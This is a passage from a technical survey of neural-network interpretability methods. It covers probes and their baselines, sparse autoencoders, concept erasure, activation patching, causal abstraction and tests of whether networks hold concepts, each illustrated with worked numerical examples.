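For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 biographies, each with one of two gender labels. Sending the first 100 labels takes 100 bits. If gender is easy to read, a probe trained on those 100 might give each correct label in the next 300 a probability of 0.9, or 0.152 bits per label. After training on 400, it might give each correct label in the last 600 a probability of 0.95, or 0.074 bits per label. The total is 190 bits. If gender is hard to read, the probabilities might be 0.5 and then 0.7, for a total of 709 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000, but the second would need far more examples to reach it. Voita and Titov also use a code that counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

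On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, Voita and Titov's large probe reached 93.7% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the activations encode the random tags better, but the code that includes the probe's weights was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267. At the next layer, the lengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison at the lowest layer with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, while codelength favored the real tags for all ten.

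Codelength is more stable than accuracy, but it still depends on the type of probe, which Alice and Bob must agree on beforehand. If they agreed on linear probes, the two units in the earlier example would not shorten the code.

### The untrained-network baseline

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Random weights mix the input but rarely erase it, so a probe can often undo enough of the mixing to do the task. The usual check is to train the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Hewitt and Liang did this with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

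| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Probe with hidden layer: accuracy | Probe with hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Probes predict parts of speech about as accurately from an untrained layer as from ELMo's second layer, and the larger probe is more accurate on the untrained layer. But the linear probe has higher selectivity on the second layer. Its accuracy on random tags is 75.7% for the untrained layer and 65.2% for the second layer, where word identity is harder to recover. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer must rely on something other than word identity. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't identify what they rely on.

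Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose weights above the word vectors were random. The trained layers gave shorter codes in nearly every comparison. For labelling phrases, the code was 603 kilobits with the first trained layer and 877 with the random one. The exception was deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There, the code that includes the probe's weights was 56.8 kilobits with the second trained layer and 54.3 with the random one, while the block-by-block code was 55 with the trained layer and 65 with the random one. So the two codes don't always agree, though Voita and Titov present them as doing so.

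Both studies kept the trained word vectors in their baselines, so comparing against them shows only what ELMo's higher layers learned. To test whether training on occupations produced a representation of gender in the biography network, the baseline should use random word vectors as well. If a probe does equally well on the untrained network, the information may still be present in the trained one, but the result gives no reason to think that training produced it.

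### Concepts as directions

A linear probe finds a direction in activation space along which its score increases. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as such directions or as flat subspaces. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes this hypothesis as an assumption behind the early work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations. The paper also mentions the possibility that some concepts lie on curved surfaces instead.

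Days of the week and months of the year are a hard case because they form a cycle. Suppose a network places the seven days at equal steps around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. If a researcher numbers the days from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), the best linear prediction of those numbers explains about 66% of the variance. This might look like partial success even though the prediction is 3 for Monday and 5 for Sunday. Any single direction must either separate the two days, although they are neighbours on the circle, or place them close together and get the numbering wrong.

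Seven linear probes, one for each day, would all succeed perfectly, since a straight line can separate any one vertex of a regular heptagon from the other six. A researcher who looked only at those scores might conclude that the network has seven independent directions, and miss the circle. A linear probe can therefore fail when the information is present, or succeed when the concept isn't a single direction. It would help to fit a probe that predicts both $\cos(2\pi d/7)$ and $\sin(2\pi d/7)$ for day $d$, and check whether its predictions place neighbouring days next to each other on held-out text. The researcher would have to suspect a circle before choosing this test.

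### Concepts that nobody named in advance

A probe can find only the concepts for which someone has supplied labels. Network dissection relaxes this a little by searching a large stock of labelled concepts for the one that best matches a given unit. If $A$ is the image region where the unit is strongly active and $B$ the region marked with the concept, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

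The method's threshold of 4% is very low. If both regions covered 100 pixels, they would need to share only 8, since 8/192 is just over 4%. A unit that responds to many other things can pass, and searching many concepts for the best match makes an accidental pass more likely. Comparing the overlaps with those of units in an untrained network would make the threshold less arbitrary.

Sparse autoencoders drop both the labels and the focus on single units. They rest on the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units, using overlapping directions, of which only a few are active for any input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. It approximates the activations $x$ by a sum $\hat x=\sum_j z_j d_j$ (plus a constant), where the $d_j$ are learned directions, known as features, and most of the amounts $z_j$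 are zero. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity. Suppose $x=2d_1+d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ have length 1 and are at right angles. Using both features gives an activity penalty of $3\lambda$ and no error. Using only $d_1$ gives a penalty of $2\lambda$ and a squared error of 1. With $\lambda=0.5$ the totals are 1.5 and 2, so keeping both features gives the lower total. With $\lambda=2$ the totals are 6 and 5, so dropping the weaker feature gives the lower total. Some newer designs fix the number of active features instead.

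The sets of features are too large for people to inspect by hand. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B whose activations consist of 2,304 numbers. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers usually collect texts or images that activate a feature and ask a language model what those inputs have in common. To score the resulting label, they give it to a language model along with fresh examples and count how often the model correctly guesses whether the feature is active.

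If guesses based on the label "surgery" are right about whether a feature is active for 90 out of 100 texts, the label describes well when the feature is active in that sample. The score may be this high even if the feature is inactive on many texts about surgery, especially when the sample contains few of them.

### How sparse autoencoders fail

The training objective can cause a feature to be inactive even when its concept is present. Suppose an autoencoder has a feature for medicine and another for surgeons, and the activations for a surgeon's biography contain one unit of each, at right angles. Activating both features incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the surgeon feature instead points in the combined direction, it can reconstruct the activations alone with a penalty of $\sqrt2\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours a medicine feature that is active for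 nurses and dentists but not for surgeons, which researchers call absorption. A larger autoencoder may also split the medicine feature into separate ones for surgery, nursing and dentistry, so the number of "medical concepts" depends partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chose.

Barez and colleagues list absorption and splitting among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change when only the random seed changes. If a gender feature appears in one training run of the autoencoder but not in the next, finding it is weak evidence about the network. This problem may be fixable, since *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a method whose features are more consistent across seeds. On 113 tasks with language models, probes limited to one or five of the method's features did about as well as probes on the strongest sparse autoencoders.

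Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features by training them on synthetic data whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, added together about 20 of them for each example, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on the sums. When all directions were equally common, three kinds accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, which activates a fixed number of features per example, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in real networks, the fourth kind recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, although all four accounted for 71% of the variance. Some of those directions occurred only about once in 300,000 examples, so it is unsurprising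 that they were missed. The equal case is more worrying, because three kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the data well using almost entirely wrong features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained autoencoders with restricted ones. One version kept the feature directions at random values, another let them turn only about 37 degrees from a random start, and a third fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for the normal ones. On predicting concepts from individual features, a test from the evaluation suite SAEBench, they scored 0.69 against 0.72.

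So a good label score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Normal training may still find some of them, because the handicapped versions also learn. Even when the directions are fixed, training decides which texts activate them. An allowance of 37 degrees is also generous. Among 73,728 evenly spread random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given target would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it, and turning that direction 37 degrees toward the target could raise the cosine to about 0.67. A stricter check would use the untrained-network baseline, fitting the autoencoder to a network with random weights. If those features received equally good labels, the labels would describe regularities in the text rather than what the network had learned.

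### Comparisons with simple probes

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods at two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder features. A language model then wrote texts containing each concept. The simpler methods learned from 144 examples per concept, 72 with the concept and 72 without it. The test also included hard negatives, which are texts that use a related word in a different sense.

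One of the simpler methods, difference-in-means, just subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it:

$$w=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h-\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h$$

A new text gets a high score if its activations point in the direction $w$. Wu and colleagues found that methods of this type, including difference-in-means, detected concepts best, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes a related finding and argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines at steering, but steering tests whether the model uses information about a concept, not whether that information is present.

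The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, because difference-in-means receives 144 labelled examples of the exact concept in the test. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, and a language model names them afterwards. If the name is wrong, the feature fails the test even if it tracks some other concept perfectly. A failure therefore counts against the feature and its label together, which matters in practice because a researcher who searches a list of labels for "gender" relies on both.

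Other tests also run labelled data through the autoencoder. A probe with access to all the autoencoder's features usually does well. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026), probes distinguished 100 classes of images with an accuracy above 0.9 for almost all the autoencoders trained on two of three image models, and mostly above 0.85 for those trained on the third. But this only shows that the autoencoders preserved the information, and probes on the original activations did well too. Limiting the probe to a few features tests whether the autoencoder has also concentrated the information about each concept in those few features.

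*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the stricter test on 113 tasks, with probes limited to one, two or five features. It averages results over ten probe seeds for each task and groups the tasks into 60 families of related concepts, so that versions of one concept do not count as independent evidence. The paper's new training method showed no advantage over the standard one at any of these limits.

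If a researcher already has a concept in mind, as with gender in the biography network, a simple probe trained on a few hundred labelled examples is a better test of whether the information is present than a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. For instance, a feature that responds to sorority membership might suggest a concept the researcher had not thought of, and a probe trained on fresh labels could then test whether the network represents it.

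## Testing whether the network uses the information

A probe may detect gender in the biography network's third layer even though no later layer uses that information. Barez and colleagues point out that it could be left over from earlier processing. To find out whether the predictions depend on it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. The conclusions they can draw from a changed output depend on how they changed the activations.

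### Erasing the information

The simplest idea is to remove the information about gender and leave everything else as intact as possible. The weights of a linear probe form a direction $w$. Projecting the activations $h$ onto the space at right angles to $w$ removes everything that this probe reads:

$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

If $w=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $h=(5,0)$, the result is $(3.2,-2.4)$, and the probe's weighted sum is zero. The same is true for every biography, so the probe always gives the same answer.

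After one direction is removed, a new probe might still find gender along another. Iterative nullspace projection (2020) therefore keeps training new probes and projecting out their directions until linear probes do no better than guessing. LEACE (2023) needs only one step. It makes the average activations for men and women equal, with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. No linear probe can then predict gender better than a constant guess, when scored on its predicted probabilities.

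Amnesic probing then runs the rest of the network on the erased activations and measures how much its performance drops. Suppose its accuracy at recognising nurses drops from 80% to 65%. The network depended on something that the erasure removed, but this need not have been gender. If the direction for "nurse" has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for gender, erasing gender shrinks any difference along the nurse direction to 60% of its length. The network could therefore get worse at recognising nurses even if no later layer uses gender.

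One control for this is to remove the same number of random directions, but it is lenient. In a layer of 768 units, 20 random directions contain on average less than 3% of the squared length of any other direction, so removing them will rarely reduce accuracy much. A more demanding control is to give the true gender labels back to the network and retrain it briefly. If accuracy fell because the network lacked gender information, it should recover. It also helps to probe for occupation before and after the erasure.

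An erasure with no effect is also hard to interpret. In the earlier example of two units, the person is a woman when exactly one unit is on. Each unit's average activation is already the same for men and women, so LEACE would change nothing, but the next layer can still compute gender from the two units and use it.

### Pushing activations along a direction

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method from 2018, measures how a classifier's output responds to a tiny change in its activations. To test whether an image classifier's zebra score depends on stripes, a researcher trains a linear probe to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images, then takes the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a tiny step in that direction raises the zebra score.

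Directions learned from random sets of images can also score far from 0.5, because the network tends to respond similarly to images of the same class. A score of 0.8 is therefore not enough on its own. The researcher repeats the procedure with many random sets, and accepts the concept only if its scores differ significantly from those of the random directions. Even then, a tiny response counts as much toward the score as a large one.

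Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. If adding the gender direction to the third layer raises the score for "nurse" much more than adding random directions of the same length, later layers respond to that direction. Large multiples can take the activations outside the range that any biography produces, so Barez and colleagues recommend checking for side effects and for stability across different strengths.

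Steering can succeed along a direction that the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that just outputs its input. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$0\times h_1 + 2\times h_2 + 1\times h_3 = x$$

Adding 1 to the second unit raises the output by 2. But this unit is 0 for every input, so it normally contributes nothing to the output.

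### Copying activations from another input

Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from a run on another input, so the inserted values are ones the network really computes. In Makelov and colleagues' example, a researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activations, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", the component seems to matter for retrieving landmarks' locations.

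Patching transfers everything that differs between the two inputs. A patch from a female nurse's biography into a male surgeon's would carry over both gender and occupation, so a test of gender should use two biographies that differ only in gender.

An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the researcher predicts from a hypothesis about what the activations store. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that some of its activations store the sum of the first two. The researcher copies these activations from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 9 to 3 and output 12. If the activations stored only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

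Unfortunately, 12 is also the right prediction if the activations store the sum of the last two numbers, because 1 + 11 = 12. Copying from (4, 7, 13) separates the two hypotheses, since the first predicts 14 and the second 21. A single swap is therefore weak evidence, and researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of many swaps for which the prediction comes true:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(b_i;\,Z\leftarrow Z(s_i))=A(b_i;\,V\leftarrow V(s_i))\big]$$

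Here $f$ is the network, $Z$ is the set of activations under test, $A$ is the hypothesised algorithm and $V$ is its variable, such as the sum of the first two numbers. Each swap copies the values of $Z$ and $V$ from runs on input $s_i$ into runs on $b_i$, and the bracket is 1 if the network and algorithm then give the same output. If they agree on 170 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 0.85.

This number also needs a baseline. Copying from (2, 1, 9) into (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6, because the first two numbers have the same sum in both. If 60 of the 200 swaps were like this, an intervention that did nothing would score 0.30.

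Such swaps are still useful in causal scrubbing, which Barez and colleagues describe. This method replaces activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks that the behaviour stays the same. If copying from (2, 1, 9) changed the answer, the activations would have to store something besides the sum.

### Causal abstraction and learned alignments

Causal abstraction extends this test from one variable to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from others, and looks for a translation from the network's activations to these variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if an intervention on the activations has the same effect, after translation, as the corresponding intervention on the variables.

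A common test case is the hierarchical equality task. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither, rather than in just one. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, stores the two results, and then compares those. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that researchers could not find these two results in separate groups of units in a trained network, but did find them after rotating the space of activations so that each result corresponded to combinations of units.

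Distributed alignment search learns the rotation. The researcher chooses how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. The method then copies those coordinates between inputs, rotates back, runs the rest of the network, and adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The final accuracy is measured on swaps not used in training.

Training the rotation raises the same problem as using a powerful probe. The rotation is trained to produce the predicted outputs, so high accuracy may reflect what the rotation learned as well as what the network does.

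### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Accuracy over swaps measures whether activations play a particular role. Barez and colleagues also propose scores for how much a behaviour depends on a component. Let $M$ be the intact network's performance on a behaviour, $M_{-S}$ its performance when reference values replace the activations of component $S$, and $M_S$ its performance when reference values replace everything except $S$. Then

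$$\text{Necessity}=1-\frac{M_{-S}}{M}\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=\frac{M_S}{M}$$

Neither formula subtracts what guessing would achieve. Suppose that a network answers questions with four options, and removing a component lowers its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.30. The necessity score is 1 − 0.30/0.90 = 0.67, which suggests that a third of the ability survives. But guessing gets 0.25. Of the 0.65 by which the network beat guessing, it has lost 0.60, so a corrected score is

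$$\frac{M-M_{-S}}{M-c}=\frac{0.90-0.30}{0.90-0.25}\approx 0.92$$

where $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. The same omission inflates sufficiency. A component that can do nothing by itself would leave the network guessing, and would still score 0.25/0.90 = 0.28. The corrected version, $(M_S-c)/(M-c)$, gives 0.

Barez and colleagues compare both scores with those of random components of the same size. This shows whether the component differs from a random one, since removing a random set might lower accuracy only to 0.88. But the comparison doesn't change the 0.67, so a reader could still conclude that much of the ability remains elsewhere in the network.

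Specificity is the component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested, ignoring signs. If removing the component lowers the score by 0.60 on the target and by 0.05 on each of four control behaviours, specificity is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. With twenty such controls it would be 0.60/1.60, or 0.375, though the component would be no less specific. Specificity scores are therefore comparable only between tests that use the same controls.

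A network may use a component that has a low necessity score, because another component may duplicate it. Makelov and colleagues mention evidence of a less obvious redundancy in language models, where later components that are inactive in normal runs become active when researchers remove another component. Testing components together can reveal redundancy, but there are many more combinations to try.

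Sufficiency tests can also fail when information is spread over several components. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, searched GPT-2, an early language model, for information about the order of two names. They focused on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. In the layer where this information mainly emerged, a learned direction in any single head had an interchange accuracy of about 0%, while a direction in the heads' combined output reached about 48%. Someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that none of them carried the information.

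### Normally dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues built their three-unit network to show a problem with copying along learned directions. To copy along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher changes the activations only by the difference between the two runs along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=h_b+\big(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b\big)\,v$$

Suppose the network runs on 1 and we copy from a run on 5. The activations are $h_b=(1,0,1)$ and $h_s=(5,0,5)$. Copying the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But copying along the direction halfway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction passes the test because it combines a unit that varies with the input and a unit that can affect the output. Neither unit contributes to the network's normal answers, since the first has no connection to the output and the second does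 not vary with the input.

The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and copied the activation's value along it between sentences with opposite orders. A successful copy makes the model prefer the wrong name. The sites they tested included an MLP layer (a block of units that processes each word's activations separately) and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output).

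| What they copied | Reduction in the log odds of the right name | Predictions changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP layer made the right name slightly more likely, so the layer doesn't seem to pass on the order of the names. Yet copying a single direction within the layer almost halved the log odds of the right name. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights cancel. When they removed a similar part of the direction in the residual stream, the reduction in log odds fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

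Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and dispute the evidence. They regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They argue that log odds can mislead, because lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log odds without changing the prediction. In GPT-2, the average odds start at about 33 to 1 for the right name. Halving the log odds reduces this to roughly 6 to 1, which still strongly favors the right name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect this large would together reliably change the answer. Both points seem fair, and they concern how much the direction matters rather than whether the layer normally uses it.

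Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the check for dormant directions also rejects genuine ones. They apply it to the third unit of the small network, which plainly carries the signal. After they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, copying from 5 into 1 gives 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains. But the remaining vector is shorter than 1, and they do not rescale it, as copying along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 again. (They write that rescaling would make the loss even larger, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

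This doesn't make the check work in the small network, because the suspicious direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The network has a single output, so any direction that affects it leaves the same remainder, and the check can't be used to distinguish between them. The MLP layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so different directions can leave different remainders. The small network therefore provides little evidence for or against the check, and the GPT-2 figures provide better evidence. Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating the small network's hidden layer makes the suspicious direction the genuine one.

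They also consider whether the GPT-2 result could arise because the MLP layer contains two directions that carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. They find this implausible because the same would have to hold for a great many layers. On either reading, a successful copy along a direction shows what the network can do with altered activations, so to support a claim about normal use, the researcher should also copy the whole component and check whether the effect survives.

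### Alignments that fit any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly restricted translation. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires it, and some concepts may not lie along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

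- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The result resembles the objection to unlimited probes. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute any variable from them and then set the altered activations so that the network produces whatever output the algorithm predicts.

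The proof shows only that such translations exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. In a small network trained on the equality task, translations limited to rotations made the network match the natural algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in earlier ones. With a flexible translation, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the method. In a network with random weights, flexible translations reached over 80% interchange accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

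The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used the task of completing sentences with the right name, and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. Flexible translations reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

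Restricting translations to rotations avoids the worst of this problem. In a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model's performance did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify the restriction from first principles. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the rotations may be learning part of the task too.

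*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem and keeps a permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, but argues that implementation alone doesn't make a good explanation. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. Similarly, a good translation should predict what the network does with inputs that weren't used to find it, and a contrived one probably won't.

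Sutter and colleagues found that interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained none of the names used for training. Their flexible translations did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so testing on ordinary held-out data is not enough.

The reply also says that even flexible networks could not learn the required translations, which would make the theorem less worrying in practice. But this fits only one of the three algorithms tested on the equality task, the one that copies the first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation was too small for it. They learned translations for the other two algorithms almost perfectly.

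A reasonable test would limit the translation in advance, train the same kind of translation on an untrained network for comparison, and compute the final score on new kinds of input.

### RAVEL and MIB

Barez and colleagues list two benchmarks that compare methods for finding such variables. RAVEL, from 2024, tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. If a researcher copies only the country from Tokyo into a sentence about Paris, a language model should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. A method that copies everything or nothing scores about 50%, so only scores well above that are informative. In the original comparison, a version of distributed alignment search trained on several attributes at once performed best.

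MIB (2025) has separate tests for finding the components responsible for a behaviour and for finding the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. In MIB's original results, distributed alignment search also did best at finding variables, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than single units. As in *AxBench*, part of this advantage is unsurprising, because distributed alignment search trains on examples of the swaps that the benchmark scores.

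## Testing whether what was found behaves like a concept

A thermostat carries information about temperature and uses it to switch the heating on, but few people would say it has a concept of temperature. Most theorists expect more of a concept, above all that a thinker can reuse it in new combinations.

### What theorists ask of a concept

The philosopher Gareth Evans called this requirement the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that John is happy and that Mary is tired must also be able to think that John is tired. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) interprets it as requiring unrestricted recombination, and contrasts it with the view of Peter Carruthers and others that partial recombination is enough for conceptual thought. If the biography network has a concept of gender, the concept should work the same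 way for surgeons as for nurses.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, start from five conditions that Jerry Fodor set out in 1998:

- Concepts are particular mental items that act as causes and effects in the mind.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a thought inherits its content from its constituents.
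- People learn quite a lot of them.
- They are public, so two people can have literally the same concept.

Other theories identify a concept with a prototype (a set of typical properties) or with all the information someone uses to sort things and draw inferences. Recombination matters less in these theories.

### Four tests on 18 invented classes

Lovering and Pavlick generated images of simple shapes in 18 classes, with 1,000 training images each. Each class combines one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two strokes (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, consists of clean ovals in a horizontal layout.

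They tested five image encoders, networks that turn an image into activations. Three were pretrained, one on the labelled photographs of ImageNet and two on captioned images as part of CLIP. The other two were trained only on the 18 classes. A linear classifier predicted the class from each encoder's output.

The tests also need two diagnostic functions. `has_concept` is a linear probe that detects a part such as "vertical". `ablate` uses the first step of nullspace projection to erase parts, and it always removes a whole dimension at once, such as all three layouts.

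Lovering and Pavlick checked whether the parts are the same across classes by training these functions on some classes and testing them on others. In the harder setting, they trained the probe for layout on three classes with the same shape and stroke. In the easier one, they trained it on 15 classes and tested it on only three new ones.

| Test | Fodor's condition | What a pass requires | Result |
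|---|---|---|---|
| `is_grounded` | Concepts apply to things and are public | Correct class names when only layout, shape or stroke changes | About 98% correct |
| `is_token_of_type` | Concepts are constituents | One probe detects a part in every class that has it | Over 99% on seen classes, about 75% on unseen ones in the harder setting |
| `is_modular` | Concepts are constituents | After erasure, probes miss the erased part but still detect the others | Largely passed |
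| `is_causal` | Concepts are causes | After erasure, the classifier guesses at the erased part but gets the others right | Failed by all five |

They left out Fodor's condition about learning, since few people doubt that such networks learn.

### What the three passes are worth

The grounding test used sets of images that differed only in the part being tested, while details such as the positions and sizes of the shapes stayed the same. Lovering and Pavlick then made the test harder by giving each class its own colour in 99% of its training images. On test images that broke this link, the pretrained models were still right about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. They argue that the drop in accuracy is not evidence against symbolic concepts, because colour could also mislead a statistical classifier built from explicit symbols.

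But the test only measures behaviour, so a network that learned 18 separate patterns, without any notion of an oval or a vertical layout, could pass it. It is also a loose test of whether concepts are public, because it compares the network with the dataset's labels. When 150 people classified the images, they agreed with those labels 63% of the time, often confusing clean and fuzzy edges. Lovering and Pavlick reply that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. That seems right, though it means the network's classifications match those of an idealised person rather than an actual one.

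`is_token_of_type` comes closer to Evans's constraint. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "rabbits" is the same concept in both premises, not merely a similar one. A probe that is right about 75% of the time in new classes seems to be better evidence that the concepts are similar than that they are the same.

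Lovering and Pavlick suggest that more varied examples help the probe find the stable features of a part. This is plausible, but it makes success in the easier setting less informative than it looks. Layout occurs in six contexts, one for each combination of three shapes and two strokes. Suppose a vertical layout shifts the activations by 1 along a direction shared by all contexts and by 2 along a direction specific to each context. A difference-in-means probe trained in one context gives its vertical images a score of 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, while the other images score 0. With a cut-off halfway, at 2.5, the probe misses every vertical image in a new context, because these score only 1.

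If the probe is trained on five contexts, each context's own direction gets a weight of only 0.4. Vertical images in those contexts then score 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, and the cut-off falls to 0.9. Vertical images in the sixth context score 1, so they exceed it. The probe generalises perfectly to the sixth context even though most of the shift is specific to each context.

For modularity, Lovering and Pavlick required accuracy above 75% on the parts they had not erased. They call this threshold arbitrary and use it to give the tests an explicit pass or fail. It is also stricter for layout and shape, where guessing gets 33%, than for stroke, where guessing gets 50%. The threshold is about 63% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy for layout and shape, and half of the way for stroke. In the harder setting, erasing one part sometimes damaged another, which is a problem for the idea that "oval"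 can combine freely with any layout.

Lovering and Pavlick count any score at or below chance on the erased part as a success. This is too lenient when the score is far below chance, because a probe that is reliably wrong is still responding to the erased part. One of the CLIP encoders scored that low on layout after layout was erased in the easier setting.

### Why the causal test failed

After `ablate` was used to remove layout, the classifier's accuracy on layout stayed far above chance, although it should have confused classes that differ only in layout. The same happened with shape and stroke. Further steps of nullspace projection lowered accuracy on all the parts, including those that should have been unaffected.

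Lovering and Pavlick offer two explanations. The encoder may have a separate code for each whole class, alongside the codes for its parts, and the classifier may use only the code for the class. Or the erasure may have failed, since it removed only linear information from the encoder's output, in a single step.

A small example suggests that both can be true at once. Take two layouts and two shapes, and give each of the four combinations its own unit:

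| Image | Activations | After erasing layout |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical ovals | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Vertical rectangles | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) |
| Horizontal ovals | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, −0.25) |
| Horizontal rectangles | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.75) |

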